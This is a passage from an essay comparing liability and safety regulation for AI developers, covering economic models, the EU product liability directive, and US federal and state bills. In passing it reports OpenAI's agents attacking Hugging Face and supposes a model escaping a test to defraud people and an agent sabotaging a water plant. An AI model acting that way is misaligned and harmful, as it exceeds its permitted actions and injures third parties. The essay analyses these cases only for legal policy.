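| Best for society | None | $2m | $5m | $25m |
| Strict liability alone | None | None | $5m | $29m |
| A $2m rule alone | $2m | $2m | $2m | $34.8m |
| A $5m rule alone | $5m | $5m | $5m | $29.4m |
| Strict liability with a $2m rule | $2m | $2m | $5m | $25.8m |

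Combining the rule with liability comes closest to the best result. The rule makes the $100m developer run tests it would otherwise skip, and liability makes the $600m developer do more than the rule requires. Without liability, the regulator should require $5m of testing instead.

This works only if the most dangerous developer has enough assets to lose. If it had just $30m, liability wouldn't make it do more than the $2m rule requires, and the $5m rule would be better. An AI accident could cost far more than its developer owns, which is a reason for stricter rules.

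According to *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, combining liability with safety rules can also be best when damages don't fully compensate for the harm, as after a death, and potential victims can change their exposure to the danger.

### When developers can't predict the legal standard

Under negligence, a developer may not know how much care a court will demand. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson argue in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), the published version of the 1987 paper, that this uncertainty can lead companies to take too much or too little care, and that a safety rule can sometimes correct the problem.

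Suppose a developer can buy rounds of outside testing for $1m each, and two rounds are best for society. Courts demand two rounds on average, but the developer can't predict how many a particular court will demand. It thinks there is a 50% chance of none, a 20% chance of one and a 30% chance of six.

| Rounds of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under negligence alone | Developer's cost if a rule requires one round | Developer's cost if a rule requires two rounds |
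|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10m | $10m | $5m | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| 1 | $7m | $8m | $3.1m | $5.2m | Not allowed |
| 2 | $5m | $7m | $3.5m | $5m | $7m |
| 3 | $4.2m | $7.2m | $4.26m | $5.52m | $7.2m |
| 6 | $3.5m | $9.5m | $6m | $6m | $6m |

Under negligence alone, the developer buys one round of testing. A second round would cost $1m and prevent $2m of expected harm, but the developer has only a 30% chance of having to pay for that harm, so the second round would save the developer only $600,000.

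In the general model, the developer's expected cost is C(x) + A(x)R(x), where C(x) is the cost of taking care x, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the chance that a court will demand more care than x. More care reduces the harm the developer may have to pay for and can also reduce the chance of having to pay at all. If courts vary widely, a little more care hardly changes that chance, so developers tend to take too little.

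If courts vary only slightly in how much care they demand, developers tend to take too much. Suppose a court has a 25% chance of demanding one round, a 50% chance of demanding two and a 25% chance of demanding three. The developer would buy three rounds, because the third would cost $1m and remove a 25% chance of having to pay for $5m of expected harm. A safety rule can't help in that case, because it can only make developers take more care.

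Now suppose courts vary as widely as in the table, and the law requires at least one round of testing. Kolstad and colleagues assume that courts will never demand less than the law requires, and that the developer raises its estimated probabilities for the remaining standards in proportion. Its estimate of the chance that a court will demand six rounds then rises from 30% to 60%. The second round now saves $1.2m in expected damages, so the developer runs it even though the law requires only one.

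If the safety rule required two rounds, the developer would expect any court to demand six, and would do all six to avoid liability. Kolstad and colleagues therefore conclude that when developers also face negligence claims, the rule should generally require less care than is best for society.

This depends heavily on what the developer infers from the rule. Suppose instead that any court that would have demanded less adopted the rule as its standard, so the chance of a court demanding six rounds stayed at 30%. A one-round rule would then change nothing, while a two-round rule would lead the developer to buy exactly two. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a comment with the same main title, say the argument needs an additional, though mild, assumption.

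AI developers probably face a lot of this uncertainty. Ball writes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because the standard of care for developers is unclear. Even a modest rule could give courts a starting point for setting one. But courts applying strict liability don't set a standard of care, so this argument for regulation applies only under negligence.

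### Acting without agreement about the risk

Weil argues that people disagree too much about the dangers of AI to write good safety rules. Some researchers expect a catastrophe soon, while others think the danger is exaggerated, so the political process could easily produce rules that are much too weak or much too strict. Liability doesn't require anyone to settle this disagreement in advance, because developers pay according to how much harm their systems cause. He also thinks safety rules are good at making companies adopt established practices but give them little reason to look for better ones.

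His argument from disagreement is strongest for accidents like the broken hip, where a court can measure the loss. For catastrophes, he relies on punitive damages after near misses, and a jury would have to estimate the same risk that people disagree about. He also wants legislatures to act early because courts may develop the law too slowly. But a majority of legislators would still have to agree that AI is dangerous enough to need strict liability.

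Some safety rules don't require much agreement about the risks either. Ramakrishnan quotes his 2025 article with Ball, which describes reducing uncertainty and disagreement about them as a chief task of regulation. Someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who doesn't could both support a rule that makes developers test their models and report the results.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one method, but they want liability to fill the gap until good rules exist and to support those rules afterwards. Liability would give companies another reason to obey rules when inspectors find it hard to check compliance. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Rules, in turn, apply even to an overconfident company that the threat of liability doesn't deter.

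Ramakrishnan has since argued more strongly for regulation. In September 2024, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. In his 2026 article, he says those capabilities are now emerging and calls regulation "urgently required". He cites Anthropic's claim that one of its models had found thousands of serious weaknesses in widely used software.

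Weil also accepts that liability needs support. For example, a developer may be unable to protect its models from hackers working for a foreign government, no matter how much it would owe after a theft. He thinks this may justify some rules, along with direct government help with security.

### Different laws in different states

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, thinks it is too early for states to impose liability for AI. According to Weil, who disagrees with him, Frazier argues that norms for AI are still forming and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently. He worries that dozens of different state laws would slow innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. In 2025, he supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on many state AI rules.

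Weil replies that the basic principles of negligence are similar across the country. He adds that strict liability sets no rules for how companies must act, so they don't have to follow different instructions in each state. But the amount they owe could still differ between states. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about when developers should pay for other people's misuse of their models, just as they disagree about gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

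A single state's strict liability law could have little effect. About one American in 300 lives in Rhode Island, so if a release leaves $4m of expected harm spread evenly across the country, strict liability in that state alone would make the developer responsible for about $13,000 of it. That amount would burden developers less than Frazier's argument suggests, but it would also give them a weaker incentive than Weil wants. A safety rule in one small state could have a much larger effect, because a developer might have to run the whole required test to sell there.

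### Private certification instead of lawsuits

Ball supports liability for many uses of AI but doubts that it is a good way to govern the development of frontier models. He mainly objects to making developers pay when customers misuse their models. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. He also imagines an ape-like species that discovers a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it, and argues that the person who sells the water shouldn't have to pay for everything the drinkers later do.

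The comparison with electricity and telephone companies is weaker if an AI developer can see what a customer is asking for and refuse. Those companies are also heavily regulated, as Ball says, so removing liability for misuse without adding regulation would give AI developers more freedom than those companies have.

He also worries that victims will sue the richest company instead of the one most at fault. In 2025, a Chinese start-up released an AI agent called Manus, which used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. He thinks that if the agent had harmed someone in the West, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, even if it had done little to cause the harm. A single bad ruling could set back the American AI industry by many months while it is competing with China.

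He proposes that a government commission license several private organisations to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. Certified developers would not be liable in tort for other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private organisation could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission could withdraw the organisation's licence.

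Ball expects competition to keep costs down and produce better ways of checking safety. But the organisations need developers to choose them, so they might also compete by being lenient. The commission is meant to prevent this, but it would need technical expertise to recognise weak standards, and Ball doubts that governments can maintain that expertise.

### Whether compliance should excuse a developer

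Suppose the law requires the $2m testing programme, and a developer completes it but then releases a system that causes a $100m accident. Under negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of carelessness, but following one is normally only some evidence of care. Under strict liability, the developer owes compensation whether or not it followed the rule. A legislature can change this by making compliance a defence, and Ball notes that many states have done so for some products that meet federal standards.

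The victims lose just as much if the developer followed the rules. The developer can still spread the cost among its customers, and it has still profited from putting other people at risk. The ex post justification therefore gives no reason to accept compliance as a defence, unless somebody else pays the victims. A public scheme that paid them would satisfy someone who only wants to spread losses, but not Epstein, who thinks the party that caused the harm should pay for it.

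For the ex ante justification, it matters whether the rule covers every precaution worth taking. Reading the test logs closely is worth its cost, as before, but no inspector can check whether anyone has done it. The table assumes that the release is valuable enough to go ahead in any case, except in the third column:

| What happens after a compliant developer causes harm | Does it have the logs read closely? | Would it release a system worth only $5m? | Who bears the loss? |
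|---|---|---|---|
| It pays the victims | Yes | No | The developer |
| It owes nothing | No | Yes | The victims |
| It owes nothing, and a public scheme pays the victims | No | Yes | Taxpayers |
| It pays the state, and the victims receive nothing | Yes | No | The victims, though the developer also pays |

A public scheme preserves compensation but loses the extra safety, while payment to the state preserves the safety but compensates nobody.

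Giving developers a defence against liability can sometimes improve deterrence. Suppose testing is voluntary, costs $2m and cuts expected harm from $10m to $4m. Courts are so unpredictable that victims win only 30% of cases, whatever the developer did. Without testing, the developer expects to pay $3m in damages. With testing, it expects to pay $3.2m, made up of $1.2m in damages and $2m for the tests, so it skips them. If a certifier offers complete protection from lawsuits to any developer that runs the tests and pays a $500,000 fee, the developer accepts because its total cost falls to $2.5m. Expected harm then falls to $4m.

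Before any accident, this arrangement makes potential victims better off as a group, because they expect to bear $4m of uncompensated losses instead of the earlier $7m ($10m of harm less $3m of damages). But anyone who is hurt loses the 30% chance of compensation they would otherwise have had. A legislator who cares mainly about prevention could accept that trade-off, while one who cares mainly about compensation would also want a fund for victims. If courts reliably made developers pay for all the harm, a strictly liable developer would run the tests anyway, and the defence would remove its reason to do more.

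Ball's defence would cover only misuse by other people, so it wouldn't have protected OpenAI when its own agents attacked Hugging Face. He accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people. If a fraudster misused a certified model, the victim could still sue the fraudster, but might never find them, or the fraudster might have no money.

A defence can also become outdated. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that protecting compliant companies would reduce their reason to go beyond the rules, and could freeze safety practices while they are immature. If researchers invented a better test, a protected developer would have no legal reason to use it until the rules changed. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe that a precaution already used by a comparable developer might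 have prevented. This would give every developer a reason to keep up with the most careful company in the industry, whatever the rules required.

A narrower defence could protect compliant developers from punitive damages for misconduct while leaving them liable for compensation. Victims would still recover their losses, and developers would still consider all compensable harm when making decisions. But the defence shouldn't cover the punitive damages Weil proposes after near misses, because those charge a developer for a risk of catastrophe that may remain even after the developer has followed every rule.

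## Which justification do current laws and bills follow?

The sponsors of American AI liability bills mostly say they want to prevent harm, but several of the bills would make victims prove carelessness or a defect. The European Union's new product liability rules don't depend on carelessness, and most of their terms make it easier for injured people to get compensation.

### The European Union's product liability directive

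The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. It applies to products that companies first sell or put into use from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The original wording covered only products marketed after 9 December, so neither directive would have applied to a product launched that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) extended the new directive to cover products launched on 9 December.

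Software now counts as a product under the EU's Product Liability Directive. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes that, under the preamble, developers of AI systems should also be treated as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

A claimant has to prove a defect, her damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how a system's ability to keep learning after release affects it. A manufacturer that can still update its software can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe at launch if the defect came from a later update or the lack of one.

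Proving a defect in an AI system can be difficult, so the directive requires courts to presume one if the company withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Courts must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The malfunction presumption resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for American negligence law, but under the directive the company has to disprove the defect, not just show that it was careful.

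Several terms seem intended mainly to get victims paid. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim from the importer, who may have had no influence on the design. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the whole amount from any of them. If the liable companies are insolvent, member states may pay victims through a compensation scheme, preferably one not funded with public money.

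The new directive does not let a contract or national law limit what a company owes an injured person. The 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for identical products with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least 70 million European currency units (the forerunner of the euro). The new directive does not require companies to carry insurance or provide for punitive damages.

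The harms the directive covers also fit compensation better than deterrence. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. Hugging Face could therefore recover nothing under it for an attack on its servers. Someone who wants to compensate those least able to bear a loss might accept this, since companies can often insure themselves. But a developer has no reason to prevent business losses unless some other law makes it pay for them.

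The directive keeps the development-risk defence, so a company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, either when it marketed the product or while it still controlled it. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded this defence for all products, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. States can keep such laws if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also add new exclusions, but only for specific categories of products, and only if the exclusions are proportionate and in the public interest. A state that wanted to exclude the defence for medical AI, for example, might have to wait six months for the Commission's opinion.

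The preamble justifies liability without fault as a fair way to share the risks of modern production, which is close to Keating's argument about fairness.

In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault under national law. The directive would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. The victim would normally still have had to prove the carelessness. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October. Businesses, and people who lose only money, therefore still depend mostly on national law.

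### Federal bills in the United States

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill's full name begins with "Aligning Incentives", and its findings mention encouraging safety. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, Durbin says that letting victims sue will force companies to develop products "with safety in mind". Some supporters emphasise the victims instead. The head of a trial lawyers' association, quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, welcomed the bill because it would let victims seek justice before a judge and jury.

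The bill offers victims four kinds of claim. As the lawyers' blog Drug & Device Law (2025) points out, two are for negligence, one in designing the system and the other in warning about it. The third is for breaking an express promise about the product. The fourth makes the developer strictly liable, even if it took all possible care, but only for a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse it in a foreseeable way.

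Many cases could depend on what counts as "unreasonably dangerous". For design claims, the bill requires proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. That requirement refers to the first kind of claim, but its wording also resembles the fourth. If courts applied it to both, strict liability would give little extra help to someone like the woman with the broken hip, because nobody knew of a safer version of the software. If they asked only how safe people could expect a delivery robot to be, she would probably win.

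Other terms help compensate victims. A company that uses somebody else's AI system can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This gives victims someone else to claim from, though it may also make companies prefer developers that can pay. The bill covers financial and reputational harm, which American negligence law often leaves out. It would also apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment over earlier harm, when it is too late to deter the conduct that caused that harm.

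The bill contains no cap on damages, no duty to insure and no rule on punitive damages. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and at the end of August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it only as introduced.

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act, which she had not formally introduced by 24 March. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), from the American law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes liability provisions much like those of the AI LEAD Act. Developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, and companies that substantially modified or intentionally misused a system would be liable as developers. The draft would also create a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm from chatbots.

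Hawley's more recent proposal is based on fault, although his argument for it sounds like one for strict liability. He presented the idea at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 and introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Chris Murphy the next day. In an op-ed quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he appealed to the principle that "You are responsible for the damage you cause". Epstein would agree with that principle and make developers pay even if they had been careful.

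But according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. The bill extends federal computer-crime law, so companies could face criminal as well as civil liability. Attorneys general could also sue to stop the conduct.

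These terms fit deterrence, and so do the sponsors' statements. Murphy wants executives to face prison, and Hawley expects companies that could be liable to give more attention to how they train their models. The threat of prison might influence executives whose company couldn't pay for a catastrophe. But the bill would do nothing about harm that happens despite a developer's care. Its scope is also narrow, since it would apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, for example, but not to a chatbot that encouraged a suicide.

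On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would clarify developers' liability for their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) also describes its aim as helping people who have been harmed claim damages. The draft emphasizes compensation more than Hawley does, though easier lawsuits would also give developers more reason to be careful.

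*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported that they were preparing new bills, including some on companies' liability. Any bills that haven't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 would have to be reintroduced.

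### Rhode Island, California and Illinois

Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design, comes closer to strict liability. Its House companion, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2025), covers models that cost more than $100m to train and versions of them that others have adapted. If a model did something that would be negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it, the developer would be strictly liable for harm to people who weren't using the model, "regardless of the degree of care" the developer took.

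The rule works much like an employer's vicarious liability, with the model in place of the employee. If the wrong depends on a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive, courts would normally presume that the model had the state of mind a person acting the same way would have. The developer could avoid liability by showing that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The developer also would not be liable if the model merely performed worse than the user expected, without doing anything that would be wrongful in a person.

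The bill would therefore not cover the doctor's model that gave a plausible but wrong diagnosis, because careful doctors make the same mistake. It would also give developers no reason to improve a system beyond the standard of a careful person, even when doing so is cheap. Suppose a driving system and a careful human driver would both fail to avoid a cyclist in dense fog, but a $50 sensor would let the system see her. Under the bill, the developer would owe no damages for the crash even if it had left the sensor out.

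The bill may also not cover purely financial losses. It covers injuries that meet the "actual harm element" of a negligence claim, and a court could decide that having money stolen by an AI agent doesn't meet it. The bill doesn't cap liability, require insurance or address punitive damages, so the developer's ability to pay would still limit both compensation and deterrence.

Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored the bill with Representative Lauren Carson, offered both justifications. She told What's Up Newp (2025), a local news site, that it would give developers an incentive to take appropriate precautions. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) begins with the legal recourse the bill would give victims. The bill's terms fit deterrence better, since only developers of expensive models would pay, and victims would get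 no help if such a developer went bankrupt.

In March 2025, a Senate committee recommended holding the bill for further study, and it went no further, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). Legislators introduced a new version in February 2026, and LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) still listed its status as "introduced" that June.

California's AB 316 has been in force since January 2026 and changes much less. If somebody sues a company that developed, modified or used an AI system, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The website Humanoid Liability explains that the law doesn't create strict liability. Defendants can still argue that they used ordinary care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that the AI didn't cause it. The law mostly preserves whatever compensation and deterrence existing law provides.

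An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, which is the opposite of strict liability. To get this protection, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each model, and follow the protocol before release. A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1bn of property damage, and it must also involve either a weapon of mass destruction or an AI system that acts on its own in a way that would be a crime for a person.

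The threshold can make it cheaper for a developer to let harm spread than to stop it. Suppose a careless developer's agent sabotages a water plant on its own, and each person injured suffers a $1m loss. If 99 people are seriously injured, the developer could owe $99m. If 100 are, the developer owes nothing, as long as it wasn't reckless and had published its documents. However, a court might well call the developer reckless if it could have stopped the damage at 99 and stood by.

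Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes laws that offer immunity in return for audits or disclosure as the "carrot", and ordinary liability as the "stick". The argument for offering immunity is that companies will be more open if they don't fear lawsuits. SB 3444 requires little in return for immunity, since the developer writes its own protocol and can redact parts of it. Unlike Ball's proposal, it doesn't require an outside body to check the developer's work, and it provides no fund for victims.

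OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land (2026). The bill went back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 after missing a deadline (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). A day after SB3444 was introduced, another senator filed the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would let victims sue developers over defective designs, poor warnings and broken warranties.

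A third Illinois bill, SB 315, relies on annual outside audits and incident reports. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the bill does not let victims sue under it.

### Laws that are strict in name

The table compares the main terms:

| Law or bill | What the victim must prove, besides harm and causation | Who pays | Justification its terms fit best |
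|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | A defect | The manufacturer, and sometimes the importer or others | Compensation |
| AI LEAD Act | Carelessness, a broken promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect | The developer, or the company using the system if the developer can't pay | Both |
| Blackburn's draft | Similar to the AI LEAD Act | The developer, and companies that modify or misuse the system | Both |
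| AI Agent Accountability Act | Missing safeguards or recklessness | The developer or operator | Deterrence |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | Conduct that would be wrongful in a person, and that the user or adapter couldn't have expected | The developer of a very large model | Deterrence |
| California AB 316 | Whatever existing law requires | Whoever is liable under existing law | Neither in particular |
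| Illinois SB 3444 (critical harms only) | Intention or recklessness, if the developer published the required documents | Usually nobody but the victims | Neither |

Foreseeability limits strict liability in different ways. In the EU, a company can avoid liability if the defect could not have been discovered. Under the AI LEAD Act, strict liability applies only if the system is dangerous in a foreseeable kind of use. In Rhode Island, the developer is strictly liable only if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model could have expected what it did. This keeps the developer from paying for something that another company should have prevented.

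The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm would impose liability without requiring negligence or a defect, so it is the closest of these proposals to the rule in Shavell's model. Its companion bill, published the same month (Future of Life Institute, 2026), would instead class frontier models as products and let courts hold several companies in the supply chain jointly liable.

At least one American plaintiff has already claimed strict liability without waiting for these bills. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, she sued over sexualised images that an AI chatbot made of her, alleging defects in design, manufacture and warnings, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). If courts accept that AI systems are products, the AI LEAD Act would change less than its sponsors suggest.

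### One injury under three laws

Suppose the robot that broke the passer-by's hip ran on a model that a large developer had trained for more than $100m. The robot company combined the model with its own software, and the fault was in the model. Both companies were careful, and her loss is again $200,000.

Under ordinary American negligence law, she probably still recovers nothing. California's AB 316 wouldn't change this, because it would stop the companies from blaming the robot's autonomy, a defense they wouldn't need.

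Under the Rhode Island bill, a court would ask whether a person who misread a ramp and drove a cart off the kerb would have been negligent. The answer is probably yes, unless the ramp was so confusing that a careful driver would have made the same mistake. The robot company had no reason to expect the accident, so the model's developer would owe her the $200,000. The bill would impose no liability on the robot company.

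Under the EU directive, a robot that speeds off the kerb has obviously malfunctioned, so the court would presume a defect. A broken hip is a typical result of that defect, so the court would also presume causation. Unless they proved the development-risk defence, both the robot company and the developer would be liable, and the injured woman could collect the full amount from either.

Passing every standard test wouldn't be enough to establish the defence. In 1997, the EU's highest court held that companies are judged against the most advanced accessible knowledge rather than the industry's usual practice. If no accessible research could have revealed the fault, the injured woman would bear the loss, except in a country that excludes the defence. But the companies could still update the robots after release, so the defence would fail if, six months before the accident, someone had published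 a test that could reveal the fault.

The results change with what people knew:

| | US negligence | Rhode Island SB 358 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have discovered the fault | She bears the loss | The model's developer pays | She bears the loss, unless national law excludes the defence |
| A researcher published a suitable test six months earlier, but few companies had heard of it | She probably bears the loss | The model's developer pays | Either company pays |
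| The robot company had seen its robots misread ramps and did nothing | The robot company pays | The robot company pays, under ordinary negligence law | Either company pays |

In the first case, only the Rhode Island bill makes anyone count the injury as a cost when deciding whether to release the model. The EU directive gives both companies a reason to keep up with research, but no reason to withhold a system because of dangers that nobody can yet discover.

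The EU directive protects her better if the model's developer is bankrupt. In the second case, she could still collect $200,000 from the robot company, while under the Rhode Island bill she would have to share whatever the developer had left with its other creditors.
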